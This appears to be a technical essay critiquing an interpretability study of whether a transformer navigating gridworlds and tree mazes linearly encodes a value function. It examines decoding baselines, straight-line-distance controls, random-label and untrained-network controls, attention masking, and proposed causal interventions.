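There is a standard result on how much reward an agent loses by acting on imprecise values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents it as a theorem of Singh and Yee from 1994. If no state's estimated value is off by more than ε, an agent that always picks the action that looks best loses at most

2γε / (1 − γ)

compared with an optimal agent. The proof divides the loss at a state into two parts. One part comes from choosing a worse action now. Its size is at most 2γε, because the estimate may be too low by ε for the best action's next state and too high by ε for the chosen one, and both are discounted by one step. The other part comes from similar mistakes later on, and is at most γ times the largest loss at any state. If L is the largest loss, then L ≤ 2γε + γL, and solving for L gives the bound.

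A steeper discount shrinks the factor in front of ε, from 198 at γ = 0.99 to 8 at γ = 0.8 and 1.33 at γ = 0.4, but it also shrinks the values themselves. With ε = 0.04 and γ = 0.8, the agent may lose up to 0.32. A square five moves from the goal is worth 0.328 and a square six moves away 0.262, so from six moves on, the theorem does not rule out losing all of the value. With the same ε and γ = 0.4, the agent may lose up to 0.053, which is more than any square four or more moves away is worth.

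This worst case can occur on the grid because the agent can stay where it is. Staying keeps it at distance d, while a step towards the goal takes it to d − 1, and the two values differ by γ^(d−1) (1 − γ). Errors of ε can reverse their order if this difference is below 2ε. Multiplying both sides of that condition by γ / (1 − γ) gives γ^d < 2γε / (1 − γ), which is the theorem's bound. So an agent six moves from the goal, with γ = 0.8 and errors of at most 0.04, might stand still forever, though it would never prefer a step away from the goal to a step towards it.

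All of this concerns the largest error, but the score of 0.04 is an average. Unless every prediction is off by exactly 0.04, some are off by more, and we can't tell from the score which ones. Large errors can still be harmless. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* points out that when an agent picks the best-looking action, its performance depends only on how the estimates rank the possible next states. For example, a ridge penalty that halves all the weights doesn't change the ranking, so the agent makes the same choices. The share of neighbouring squares that the decoder ranks correctly, measured at each distance from the goal, would be a better score of how well the decoded values can guide an agent.

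Even if the decoded values ranked neighbouring squares perfectly, this would show only what an agent could do with those values, not how the network selects actions. Fang and Rajan's decoder predicts the value of the single square that the query token encodes. Comparing neighbours would therefore require a separate run of the network for each one, whereas the network selects an action in a single run.

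### The tree maze

The second type of environment is a tree maze with seven levels. The top level has one state, and each state above the bottom level leads to two states on the next level down. The maze has 127 states in total, and the goal is always at one of the 64 dead ends, or leaves.

The layout matches that of a labyrinth that Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues built for mice (*Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, 2021). It had 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, one of which had a water port. The shortest path to the water took six steps from the entrance and 12 from a dead end in the opposite half of the maze. As on the grid, each turn away from the shortest path added two steps. Thirsty mice learned the direct route from the entrance after about ten rewards.

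Between two places in a tree there is only one route that doesn't double back. From most states the agent has to climb towards the top before it can descend to the goal, so the typical distance is much longer than on the grid:

| Moves to goal | Share of pairs on the grid | States in the tree maze |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 58% | 6 (5%) |
| 4–6 | 38% | 16 (13%) |
| 7–9 | 3% | 33 (26%) |
| 10–12 | none | 72 (57%) |

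The six closest states are the goal, one state that is one move away, two that are two moves away and two that are three moves away. These numbers are the same for every goal because all leaves are in equivalent positions.

Fang and Rajan found that the decoder fits V* well in the tree maze at γ = 0.4, but the decoded values are informative only near the goal. They give the range as 2–3 steps in the main text and 1–2 steps in the appendix. The difference is small relative to the maze, since even a range of 3 steps covers only six of the 127 states. At γ = 0.8, where values would be useful over longer distances, the decoder's R² was at most 0.53.

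They also found that the error rises with γ. Part of this rise occurs because the values themselves are larger at higher γ, so even a decoder that always guesses the median has a larger error. In the tree maze, the median is the value at ten moves, which is 0.107 at γ = 0.8 and about 0.0001 at γ = 0.4.

| Discount factor | Error of the median guess, grid | Error of the median guess, tree maze |
|---|---|---|
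| 0.4 | 0.120 | 0.016 |
| 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.034 |
| 0.8 | 0.151 | 0.081 |
| 0.9 | 0.101 | 0.092 |

At a discount factor of γ = 0.4, almost every state in the tree maze has a value close to zero, so a decoder can reach an error of 0.016 by predicting values near zero for every state. At γ = 0.8 this baseline error is five times as large, so a decoder's error could grow by the same factor without the decoding being worse. On the grid, the scale of the values matters less between γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.8, and the baseline error falls again at higher discount factors.

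These baselines count every state equally, but the test data contain only visited states, which are probably closer to the goal than average. If exploration covered only the 22 states within six moves of the goal, the median guess would have an error of 0.086 at γ = 0.4 and 0.136 at γ = 0.8. The effect of scale would then be a factor of 1.6 instead of five. The true factor depends on how far the agent explored, but it is probably between 1.6 and five.

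### How to read an R² of 0.53

R² already takes the spread of the values into account, so scale alone can't explain the poor fit at γ = 0.8. But R² has the opposite weakness at γ = 0.4, where a few states near the goal account for nearly all the variance. Suppose a decoder gives exact values up to a certain distance and the same average value to all states beyond it. With all states equally common, its R² would be:

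| Exact values up to | Grid, γ = 0.4 | Grid, γ = 0.8 | Tree maze, γ = 0.4 | Tree maze, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the goal only | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| 1 move | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| 2 moves | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| 3 moves | above 0.99 | 0.95 | above 0.99 | 0.69 |

In the tree maze at γ = 0.4, a decoder that recognises only the goal has an R² of 0.82. One that also recognises the single state next to the goal reaches 0.95, even though it treats the other 125 states as identical. The good fit at γ = 0.4 is therefore weak evidence for a value function, because it would appear in almost any network whose activations mark the goal and its immediate surroundings.

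At γ = 0.8, the best reported R² of 0.53 falls between the scores for exact values up to one move (0.41) and up to two moves (0.59), which agrees well with the "1–2 steps" in the appendix. However, a decoder with some imprecise information about every state could also reach this R², for example if its values had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. If these errors were independent and normally distributed, comparing a step towards the goal with a step away would give the wrong result about 5% of the time at three moves from the goal, 15% at five moves and 37% at ten. The decoded values would then still be of some use at five moves, but close to guesswork for most of the maze.

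So on either reading, no layer contains a linearly readable V* that could guide an agent to the goal from the far half of the tree. This counts against the idea that the network compares accurate, linearly stored values in the tree maze. The result is less decisive than a comparable failure on the grid would be, because a weighted sum may miss values stored in another form. Graded values are also less necessary here. Only seven states lie on the route from the top of the tree to the goal, including both ends, and the correct move from each of the other 120 is up, so the network could choose correctly in those states without representing the distance to the goal.

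The decoder may also explain part of the difference between the grid and the tree maze. Only 21 of the 25 grid squares serve as goals in the decoder's data, which gives 21 × 25 = 525 combinations of goal and square. A decoder with 512 weights could come close to storing a separate value for each. If all 64 leaves serve as goals, the tree maze has 8,128 combinations. A decoder of the same size can't store that many separate values, so it can be accurate only if the activations are organised by value or distance. The low R² in the tree would then be the more trustworthy score, and the grid score might partly result from the small board.

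*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a quantity linearly decodable at some point in a network if a linear probe predicts it there with a low squared error. The threshold for a low error is a matter of judgement, and Fang and Rajan's results show why it helps to state the environment and discount factor along with the verdict. At γ = 0.8, V* is decodable on the grid by any reasonable threshold, at least for the kind of task the network was trained on, but in the tree maze nearly half of the variance remains unexplained. The same work also measures how much a network's output changes when researchers replace the activation along the probe's direction with its value from another input. A decoding score does not measure this effect, so even with an error of 0.04 on the grid, the network might not act differently if the decoded value changed.

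## Telling value apart from distance, position and direction

On an open grid with one goal, V* = γ^d depends only on d, the number of moves to the goal. A probe may therefore predict V* accurately from anything in the activations that varies with d, such as the straight-line distance or the similarity between two state codes. The network need not use any of these as a value to compare actions.

Fang and Rajan ran one control for this problem, comparing V* with a rival target. They do not report the correlations and baselines used below to assess it. Those were calculated for a 5×5 board without walls, with γ = 0.8 and all 625 pairs of agent and goal squares equally common.

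### The straight-line control

The rival target is the straight-line value, V_e = γ^(d_e), where d_e is the Euclidean distance between the agent and the goal. The agent can't move diagonally, so d_e is often shorter than any route it could take. The two distances agree when the goal is in the same row or column and differ most along the diagonals:

| Goal relative to the agent | Moves | Straight-line distance | V* | V_e |
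|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same row, 4 columns away | 4 | 4.00 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 row and 3 columns away | 4 | 3.16 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 2 rows and 2 columns away | 4 | 2.83 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 2 rows and 3 columns away | 5 | 3.61 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

The first and last rows have opposite orders under the two targets. A goal two rows and three columns away takes one more move to reach than a goal four columns away in the same row, but is closer in a straight line.

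Fang and Rajan fitted decoders for V* and V_e and found a lower error for V_e. They had suspected that the high accuracy for V* came from the spatial organisation of the activations, because a linear decoder could predict V* fairly well if the activations contained the agent's location. Since V_e ignores which moves are possible, they concluded that the network's strategy probably has more to do with learning the Euclidean layout of the board than with learning a value function over actions.

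### How different the two targets are

V* and V_e have a correlation of 0.976. If the activations contained only an exact V_e, the best weighted sum would predict V* as 1.16 V_e − 0.16, with a mean absolute error of 0.036. The reported error for V* in the last layer is 0.04, so straight-line distance alone, with a little noise, would be enough to produce it. The reverse is nearly as true, since activations that contained only V* would predict V_e with an error of 0.029.

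Comparing raw errors also favours V_e because V_e varies less. Always guessing the median gives a baseline error of 0.151 for V* but only 0.131 for V_e. An error of 0.04 for V* is 26% of its baseline, and the same share of the V_e baseline is 0.035. An error of 0.038 for V_e would therefore be lower than the V* error in absolute terms but higher relative to its baseline.

This bias probably doesn't explain the whole result. Suppose the activations contained V* plus enough random noise to give an error of 0.04. A decoder for V_e would then have an error of about 0.043, because the mismatch between the two targets adds more error than the smaller spread of V_e removes. With this kind of noise, V_e would have the lower error only if the error for V* were above about 0.05. The lower error for V_e is therefore some evidence against a code that contains only V*, provided that the visited squares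 in the test data resemble the whole board. If the activations instead contained only V_e plus noise, an error of 0.04 for V* would go with an error below 0.02 for V_e. An error for V_e between these two predictions would suggest a mixture of V* and V_e, or a code that is neither.

A fair comparison would divide each error by the error of a constant guess on the same test rows, or use R². It would also resample whole environments to get confidence intervals.

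The predictions would be even more informative. For goals four moves away, a decoder for V* that relied entirely on V_e would predict 0.32 for a goal in the same row, 0.42 for a goal one row and three columns away, and 0.46 for a goal two rows and two columns away. The correct value is 0.41 in all three cases. A decoder that relied on the number of moves would make the same average prediction for all three. Fang and Rajan's plots of predicted against actual values combine these cases, but the data needed to separate them already exist.

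On an open board, this test can reject a code that contains only V_e, but it can't reject every code for straight-line distance. A 5×5 board has only 15 different straight-line distances, and each corresponds to exactly one number of moves. If the activations had a separate unit for each distance, a weighted sum of those units could produce V* perfectly, even though the network had not computed the number of moves.

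### Straight-line values would also guide the agent

The second step in Fang and Rajan's inference, from "straight-line distance" to "not a value function", is weaker than it looks. On an open board, every move that shortens the route to the goal also shortens the straight line to it, and every move that lengthens the route also lengthens the line. An agent that chose its moves by comparing V_e between neighbouring squares would therefore take a shortest path from anywhere, just as it would with V*.

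When two moves are equally good, V_e only breaks the tie. If the goal is one row and three columns away, a move along the row leaves a straight-line distance of 2.24 and a move along the column leaves 3.00. The agent would choose the first, which is correct because both moves lie on a shortest path.

A network could learn V_e as a substitute for V* and use it exactly as a model-free learner uses values. Training on optimal actions would not penalise the substitution, because both would lead to the same actions. If the result for V_e remains after normalisation, it shows that the activations follow straight-line geometry more closely than the number of moves, but it leaves open whether the network uses that geometry as a map or as a measure of how good a square is.

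### Position alone predicts very little

It is easy to test whether the agent's location is enough to predict V*. The goal varies between tasks, so V* depends on where the goal is as well as where the agent is. If the goal were always in the same place, V* would depend only on the agent's location, and a decoder with one unit per square could store the 25 values.

The agent's position then accounts for only 5% of the variance of V*, and adding the goal's position raises the share only to the 11% mentioned earlier. The corresponding shares for V_e are slightly higher:

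| What the activations contain | R² for V* | R² for V_e |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's position, one unit per square | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| The agent's and the goal's positions, one unit per square for each | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Rows to the goal and columns to the goal, one unit for each number | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| V_e | 0.95 | 1 |
| V* | 1 | 0.95 |

If the errors are normally distributed, an average error of 0.04 corresponds to an R² of about 0.93, far higher than the decoder could reach from separate codes for the agent's and goal's positions. The decoder therefore needs a joint code of the two positions, because a spatial map of the board is not enough by itself, however accurate it is.

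The third row of the table also shows that the straight-line control can distinguish some joint codes. If a network tracked the number of rows and columns to the goal separately, the decoder's error would be lower for V* (0.025) than for V_e (0.036). Fang and Rajan found a lower error for V_e, which counts against such a code as the main source of the decoder's accuracy.

### Decoded position and direction

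Fang and Rajan also directly decoded the agent's position and the angle from the agent to the goal. By the second layer, a linear decoder at the query token predicts the agent's row and column with a total error of less than one square, compared with 2.4 for always guessing the centre of the board. The position decoder is more accurate in the corners than in the interior. The angle decoder is also accurate by the second layer. At the context tokens, decoders can find both quantities for the squares in the recorded transitions.

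The angle can't explain the accuracy for V* either, although it depends on the agent and the goal together and so is a candidate for the joint code. As with row and column numbers, mirroring the board flips the sign of the angle's sine or cosine without changing V*. A weighted sum of the agent's row and column and the angle's sine and cosine therefore has an R² of exactly 0 for V*, excluding cases where the agent is on the goal and the angle is undefined.

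A more flexible decoder could do better by combining position and angle. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates three questions: whether the information is present, whether it is linearly decodable, and how complex a decoder has to be to extract it. Position and angle fall short on the first question, because together they contain only part of the information about value. For example, the agent's exact square and the exact direction of the goal don't determine whether a goal straight to the right is one column away or four. The best possible predictions from these two facts have an R² of 0.76 and a mean absolute error of 0.059, while a linear decoder on the real activations achieves a lower error of 0.04.

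So the activations contain information about distance as well as position and direction. This is a little surprising because, in Fang and Rajan's account, the network selects actions by the angle to the goal and does not need distance. The distance information may be a by-product of computing the angle. To find the direction from one square to another, the network has to combine their positions, and the nonlinear feed-forward step can turn the result into features that also vary with distance. Decoders for the goal's row and column at the query token, and for the number of rows and columns between agent and goal, would help identify these features.

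### Geometry that the inputs already contain

The advantage of V_e may also come from the inputs. To generate the ten-number state codes, Fang and Rajan start from a matrix with an entry for every pair of squares,

D_ij = σ^(Euclidean distance between squares i and j),

where σ is a number between 0 and 1. They multiply the column for each square by a matrix of random numbers and scale the result to length one. The formula for D_ij is the formula for V_e with σ in place of γ. Two squares that are close in a straight line therefore tend to have similar codes, whatever the number of moves between them.

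An attention head that compared the code in the query token with the code of the rewarded square would get a rough measure of straight-line distance without using the recorded moves. The measure would be noisy because codes of only ten numbers are often similar by chance. Two unrelated random codes of this length typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 or -0.3. The measure is unlikely to produce an error of 0.04 by itself, but it could bias the activations towards V_e.

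*Excess Separability* (2026), a study of how to detect test questions in a language model's training data, requires a control for this kind of shortcut. Besides a test with random labels, it compares the probe with the strongest classifier built from surface differences between the two sets of items. On the grid, the equivalent baseline would be the best prediction of V* and V_e from the similarity between the agent's code and the goal's code. The raw query token is not a sufficient baseline because it contains no information about the goal.

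Fang and Rajan did compare the activations with raw inputs, but on kernel alignment, their measure of overall geometry. This measure compares the similarities between activations for different squares with a matrix of γ^D, where D is the number of moves between the squares. They also trained networks on codes without spatial correlations, but tested these mainly in the tree maze. Repeating the comparison of V* and V_e for a grid network trained on uncorrelated codes would show how much of the straight-line geometry comes from the inputs. If V_e kept its advantage, the network would have to be inferring the geometry from recorded moves.

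### Walls, missing rewards and unseen goals

Walls would make the two distances differ much more than they can on an open board. Suppose a wall runs between columns 2 and 3 from row 1 to row 4, leaving a gap only in row 5. An agent in row 1, column 2 is next to a goal in row 1, column 3, but it has to walk down four squares, across one and up four. V_e is 0.8 and V* is 0.8^9, or 0.13. An agent that followed V_e would push against the wall. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used grids of this kind with a language model.

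Fang and Rajan's grids all have the same layout, without inner walls, so their network never encountered any in training. A fair test would need a new network trained on boards with varying walls. If the decoder then predicted V* better than V_e, straight-line geometry could no longer explain the result. Their tree maze is a partial substitute because it has routes but no straight lines, and V* is much harder to decode there. This fits their view that the grid result depends on geometry. But the tree maze is also much larger, and its goals are farther away, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of geometry.

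Another control sets the reward to zero in every context token. Without the reward to show which square is the goal, the decoder's R² for V* should drop to about 0.05, the share of variance that the agent's position explains. A higher score would mean that information about the goal is leaking in some other way, for example through which squares the record covers. Fang and Rajan ran this ablation for the overall geometry of the activations but not for the value decoder. On the grid, kernel alignment hardly changed, although the rewarded square sometimes moved away from the others when the reward was present.

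That result is indirect evidence about the value decoder. Most of the differences in V* depend on the goal, but the main geometry of the activations is nearly the same with or without a goal. The decoder must therefore rely on patterns that contribute little to the overall geometry. A plot of the activations that looks like a map of the board confirms that they encode position, but it doesn't explain how a weighted sum of them can predict V*.

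Testing the decoder on unseen goals, as suggested earlier, would show whether it has only stored combinations of agent square and goal square. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) recommends a related test for image models, fitting a probe on images in one visual style and evaluating it on another. Fang and Rajan's decoder already has to transfer to new state codes, which is demanding, but it doesn't have to transfer to new goals.

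### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, the real task is to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its label. A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence of how ELMo represents parts of speech.

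As a control for the grid, one could assign each of the 525 combinations of agent square and goal square a random number drawn from the actual distribution of V*, and use the same numbers in all environments. A decoder that predicted these numbers well would be able to memorise combinations, so its accuracy for V* would be suspect. Fang and Rajan did not run this control.

Other ways of scrambling the labels preserve more of their structure. *Refit the Probe* (2026) exchanges whole label sequences between inputs. On a task with nested brackets, control accuracy stayed at 24%, which a probe could achieve from sequence position alone, while the real probes reached 100%. The equivalent on the grid would be to exchange whole value maps between environments. Each map would still be smooth and have a single peak, but the peak would be in the wrong place. A sound decoder should again fall to an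 R² of about 0.05.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a similar confounder. Its probes predict success or failure from hidden states at different positions in a chain of thought, and the success rate varies with position. One control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position. Probes trained on the real labels outperformed this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

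On the grid, this method would work well for the agent's position. Shuffling V* among rows with the same agent square keeps the square's average value and removes the connection with the goal. The method would fail for straight-line distance, because all pairs of squares at the same straight-line distance have the same V* and shuffling among them changes nothing.

Random labels also have weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks don't resemble natural language, since the best model for them is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that success on a control task depends only on the probe. Accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one, so it depends on the activations too.

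The first objection is particularly relevant to the grid because V*, unlike random numbers, changes gradually from square to square. A decoder could fail on random numbers and still succeed on any smooth function of the distance to the goal. Passing this control would rule out memorisation, but it would not help decide between V* and V_e. A smooth rival target such as V_e is the better control for that purpose.

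### An untrained network

The last control is to fit the same decoder to a network with random weights. If it does nearly as well there, its accuracy on the trained network can't be evidence of something that network learned.

Probes can score nearly as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) fitted linear probes for chemical properties to a network trained to construct molecules and to an untrained copy. The probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one, and the trained network led by at most 0.036 on any property. Training had clearly taught the network to build good molecules, but these probes could not detect what it had learned. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) could likewise decode several intermediate results from an arithmetic transformer before training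 it.

Kutluozen and colleagues explain why random networks can do so well. A wide layer with random weights computes many different nonlinear functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth quantity. In their simulation, the input was a fixed nonlinear transformation of a point in a square. A linear probe on an untrained network recovered the point's coordinates almost perfectly once the layer had about 100 units, fewer than the 512 in Fang and Rajan's activations.

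The grid is a harder case for random weights because the codes change with every environment. The same ten numbers can stand for a corner in one environment and the centre in another, so a fixed random transformation can't turn them into a position. The network also has to find the rewarded transition among many others, and untrained attention would probably spread its weight almost evenly over the record. An untrained copy would therefore probably do much worse than the trained network, perhaps with a small advantage for V_e because nearby locations have similar codes. Fang and Rajan did not run this test for the value decoder, though it needs only new random weights and the same 600 tasks.

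A clear gap between the trained and untrained networks would show that training created the joint code of agent and goal, but not what kind of code it is. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, probes for parts of speech were almost equally accurate on an untrained network (96.3%) and on the second layer of ELMo (96.6%). On the random labels, the probe did much better with the untrained network, at about 76% against 65%, because individual words were easier to identify from its activations. Only the two controls together revealed that the networks supported similar part-of-speech accuracy by different means.

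## Whether the model uses the value that can be decoded

A quantity is decodable if a researcher can read it from a network's activations, and used if the network's output depends on it. The scores discussed so far measure only decodability. To test whether the network uses V*, a researcher has to change something inside it and see whether its choice of action changes.

### A single value does not select a move

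Take the example board again, with the goal in row 2, column 4 and γ = 0.8, and put the agent in row 4, column 2. The value of this square is 0.41. To choose a move by value, the agent needs the values of the squares it could reach, or the values of its five actions, which are γ times those numbers:

| Action | Next square | Value of next square | Value of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Row 3, column 2 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
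| Right | Row 4, column 3 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Stay | Row 4, column 2 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Down | Row 5, column 2 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Left | Row 4, column 1 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

Both columns of values show that up and right are equally good. The value 0.41 alone doesn't show this, because five squares on the board have it, including the top left and bottom right corners. The agent should go right or down from the top left corner and left or up from the bottom right, so no rule that turns 0.41 into a move can be right in both. The value of the current square determines the action only at the goal, where it is 1 and the agent should stay.

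The fact that V* can be decoded could still be a sign that the model chooses actions by their value since, as noted earlier, linearly readable action values would make V* readable too. But a model that chose this way would compare action values, and Fang and Rajan report no decoder for those.

The decoder's error of 0.04 at γ = 0.8 is for the last layer. In a standard network of this type, only a rescaling step and one more weighted sum lie between that layer and the action scores. Apart from the rescaling, a change in V* along one direction therefore shifts the five scores by the same amounts wherever the agent is. It can make "stay" more likely near the goal, but it can't favour "up" in one square and "down" in another. If the network uses V* to choose between the four moves, it must do so in an earlier layer, so that later layers can still combine V* with other information.

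### Which memories affect the decision

Fang and Rajan used two methods to find out which context tokens influence the chosen action. One is integrated gradients, which compares the actual input x with a baseline input x′. If F is the network's output for the optimal action, the attribution of input number i is

A_i = (x_i − x′_i) × (average of ∂F/∂x_i along the straight line from x′ to x).

The baseline x′ was the same record of exploration as x, but with all actions set to zero, and the researchers averaged the gradient over 20 steps. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), so they divide the total effect of the change among the inputs. State codes and rewards are identical in x and x′, so their attributions are zero. The method therefore measures where in the environment the recorded moves matter, and it would miss a context token that matters only because it contains the reward.

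In both the grid and the tree maze, attributions were high for transitions near the agent and near the goal, and low or absent in between. Fang and Rajan found the same pattern in tree mazes with a six-layer network and with a network trained on state codes without spatial correlations.

The other method is attention masking. The researchers chose a state on the path from the agent to the goal and blocked attention from the query token to every context token involving that state. They masked one layer at a time and measured the rise in cross-entropy loss, which is higher when the network gives the correct action less probability. On average over 50 environments, masking states midway to the goal made no difference. On the grid, masking states near the agent or the goal raised the loss, but only in layer 2.

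Both results bear on whether the network plans a path. A planner can search forwards from the agent or join short stretches of path into longer ones, but either way it has to retrieve the transitions in the middle of the path. If the network can do without them, it is probably not planning a route when it makes its decision.

This conclusion has two limits. First, masking one state on an open board removes only some of the possible routes. In the example, six shortest paths lead from row 4, column 2 to the goal, and each square between them is on only some of the six. The result is more convincing in the tree maze, which has a single direct route between any two states. Second, the masks affect only the query token. Context tokens still exchange information with each other, so they could have computed parts of a route before the query token uses that information. Fang and Rajan restrict their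 test to computation at the query token, and they propose that context tokens do something like this in the tree maze.

Neither test is evidence against stored values in general. A Q-learning agent looks up the values of the actions in its current state and needs no information about states midway to the goal, so it would also pass the masking test. The case against a value function therefore depends mainly on the decoding results. The masking test adds to that case because, on the grid, the query token needs to attend to tokens near the goal. It would not need to if the network had already stored action values in the context tokens for the agent's square.

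### The angle to the goal

For the grid, Fang and Rajan propose that the context tokens first combine neighbouring transitions into a common spatial layout, layer 2 then computes the angle from the agent to the goal, and the network then picks an action in that direction.

Their evidence for the layout is that context tokens attend mostly to nearby locations in layer 1 and more widely in layer 2, as if the network joined local pieces first. Position and angle are both decodable by the second layer (see the previous section). The masking result also points to layer 2, because the query token needs information from both ends of the path there.

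Unlike V*, the angle to the goal is enough to choose a move. From row 4, column 2, the goal is diagonally up and to the right, and either move is correct. From the top left corner, the goal is 18° below the horizontal, so the closest move is right. From the bottom right corner, it is 18° to the left of vertical, so the closest move is up. On an open board, the move closest to the angle always lies on a shortest path, except on the goal itself, where the angle is undefined and the agent should stay. That is the only decision for which V* is sufficient, so the network could use the angle to choose a direction and something like V* to detect that the agent has reached the goal.

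However, the evidence for the angle has some of the same weaknesses as the evidence for value. Fang and Rajan decode the angle but don't change it to see whether the agent turns. Masking tokens near the goal in layer 2 would also harm a network that computed distances or action values there. The angle account is more plausible because it explains how the network could choose an action and why it takes shortcuts, but the experiments don't rule out other causes.

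### Tagged paths in the tree maze

In the tree maze, going up to the parent is the correct move everywhere outside the path from the root to the goal. On that path, the agent has to go left or right until it reaches the goal. When Fang and Rajan removed the rewards from the record, the network went to the parent from nearly everywhere except the root, so going to the parent seems to be its default.

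They propose that the network uses tags to override its default move, which is up. Context tokens exchange information until those on the path from root to goal are tagged. At the query token, the network then searches for a tagged token that contains the current state. If there is one, the network takes the left or right move from that token. Otherwise, it goes up.

The main evidence comes from forcing the query token in the last layer to attend only to selected context tokens:

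| Tokens the query token may attend to | Effect on the output |
|---|---|
| All tokens involving the current state | None |
| Only those on the path, moving towards the goal | None |
| Only those on the path, moving away from the goal | None |
| Only those not on the path | Worse predictions |

These experiments test sufficiency, whereas the masking experiments test necessity. The tokens for the current state contain everything the last layer still needs, so earlier layers have already brought information about the goal to them. Logistic regression can also decode from context tokens whether they are on the path and which action would reverse the recorded move. The reverse action is useful because an agent that has found the reward in a dead end has to go back up the way it came. The record then contains these upward moves, and reversing each one gives the left or right move that leads back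 to the goal.

The decoder for path membership becomes accurate in earlier layers for tokens very close to the goal or very far from it, and in later layers for those in between. This fits a process in which the tags spread outwards from the goal. A network that works this way has done some planning in advance, but it stores something closer to a list of correct moves than to a value function, because the tags don't encode the distance to the goal.

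The tags could also explain the partial success of the value decoder. If all 127 states are equally common, a decoder based only on whether the agent is on the path from root to goal would have an R² of 0.44 for V* at γ = 0.8. Distinguishing the goal from the rest of the path would raise this to 0.52. Fang and Rajan do not make this calculation, but their best decoder reached 0.53. The match could be a coincidence, especially since their test data include only visited states. Still, the decoder may have found little more than the three categories that the network needs to choose whether to stay, turn left or right, or go up.

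### How to intervene on the value direction

None of these experiments changes the decoded value. Fang and Rajan mask attention and trace gradients back to the input, but report no intervention on the direction in activation space along which their decoder reads V*. Such an experiment would not need any new training of the network:

1. Fit the decoder for V* to activations at the query token after, for example, layer 2. Because it uses standardised inputs, divide each weight by the standard deviation of its input to get the weights v for the original activations. The unit vector u = v / |v| is then the direction in which the decoded value rises fastest.
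2. Run the network on new tasks, pause it after layer 2, and replace the activation h by h − [u · (h − m)] u, where m is the average activation. The decoded value is now the same average for every square, while the other 511 perpendicular directions keep their content.
3. Let the network finish, and record the probability of the correct action and the share of runs that reach the goal.
4. Repeat this with many random directions in place of u.
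5. In a separate experiment, add (Δ / |v|) u to the activation, which raises the decoded value by exactly Δ.

Removing random directions shows how much damage any removal of this size would do. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and an arbitrary direction in 512 dimensions may carry almost no variation, so removing it would be harmless however the network works. Random directions with about the same variance as u make a better comparison. Directions from decoders fitted to shuffled values are another option.

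The single-square example shows what to expect from step 5. Suppose the agent is in row 4, column 2 and the researcher raises the decoded value from 0.41 to 1. If the network uses V* to recognise the goal, the agent should now stay where it is. A higher V* should not change its move from "up" to "left", so that change would suggest that the edit had disturbed something else. To test whether the network compares action values, the researcher would need a decoder for each action and could swap the decoded values of "up" and "down". If the agent then moved down, this would be strong evidence that the network chooses actions by their values. The researcher can test the angle account in the same way, by changing the decoded sine and cosine to rotate the angle by 90° and checking whether the agent's moves rotate with it.

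If removing u does no more harm than removing a random direction, the network may not use the value at all, or it may use a second copy. Activations often contain the same information in several correlated directions, so a new decoder fitted after the removal might still recover V*. The researcher can remove directions repeatedly until no decoder succeeds, though each round also removes more unrelated information. Later layers might also rebuild the value from the context tokens, which the edit leaves intact. Running the test after every layer, and in several layers at once, would help detect this.

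A removal that harms performance is also ambiguous. The decoder's weights are chosen to predict V*, and may overlap with directions that encode the angle or the agent's position. If the angle decoder becomes less accurate after the removal, the loss of the angle could explain the agent's mistakes. The edit may also create an activation that the network never produces by itself, such as one with a decoded value of 1 and an angle that points to a goal four moves away. The network may then fail because it was not trained on anything similar. Keeping the edited values within their normal range reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the combination can be unusual even when each part is normal. A specific change that the researcher predicted in advance is therefore better evidence than a general drop in performance.

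### What interventions found in other networks

Researchers have carried out tests of this kind on several small networks, with mixed results.

Darade and Thorat trained ten-layer transformers to take a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and output the digit of N at that position in base B (for 255 in base 16, the digit at position 1 is 15). The obvious method computes N / B^D as an intermediate step. A linear probe at the token for D predicted this quotient with an R² of 0.96, and the networks answered 99.83% of new problems correctly on average.

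To test whether the output tokens use the quotient, the researchers replaced the information these tokens receive from the token for D with the corresponding information from another problem. If this information included the quotient, a different N or B should have changed the answer. The answer never changed when the other problem differed only in N or only in B. When it differed only in D, the network gave the other problem's answer in 99.84% of cases. The output tokens therefore use the digit position from the token for D but not the quotient, although a probe can decode the quotient there. The experiment tests this route between tokens rather than a probe direction, so the network may still use the quotient elsewhere. For the grid, a similar exchange between two runs could show whether the query token receives the goal's position or a finished value from the context tokens.

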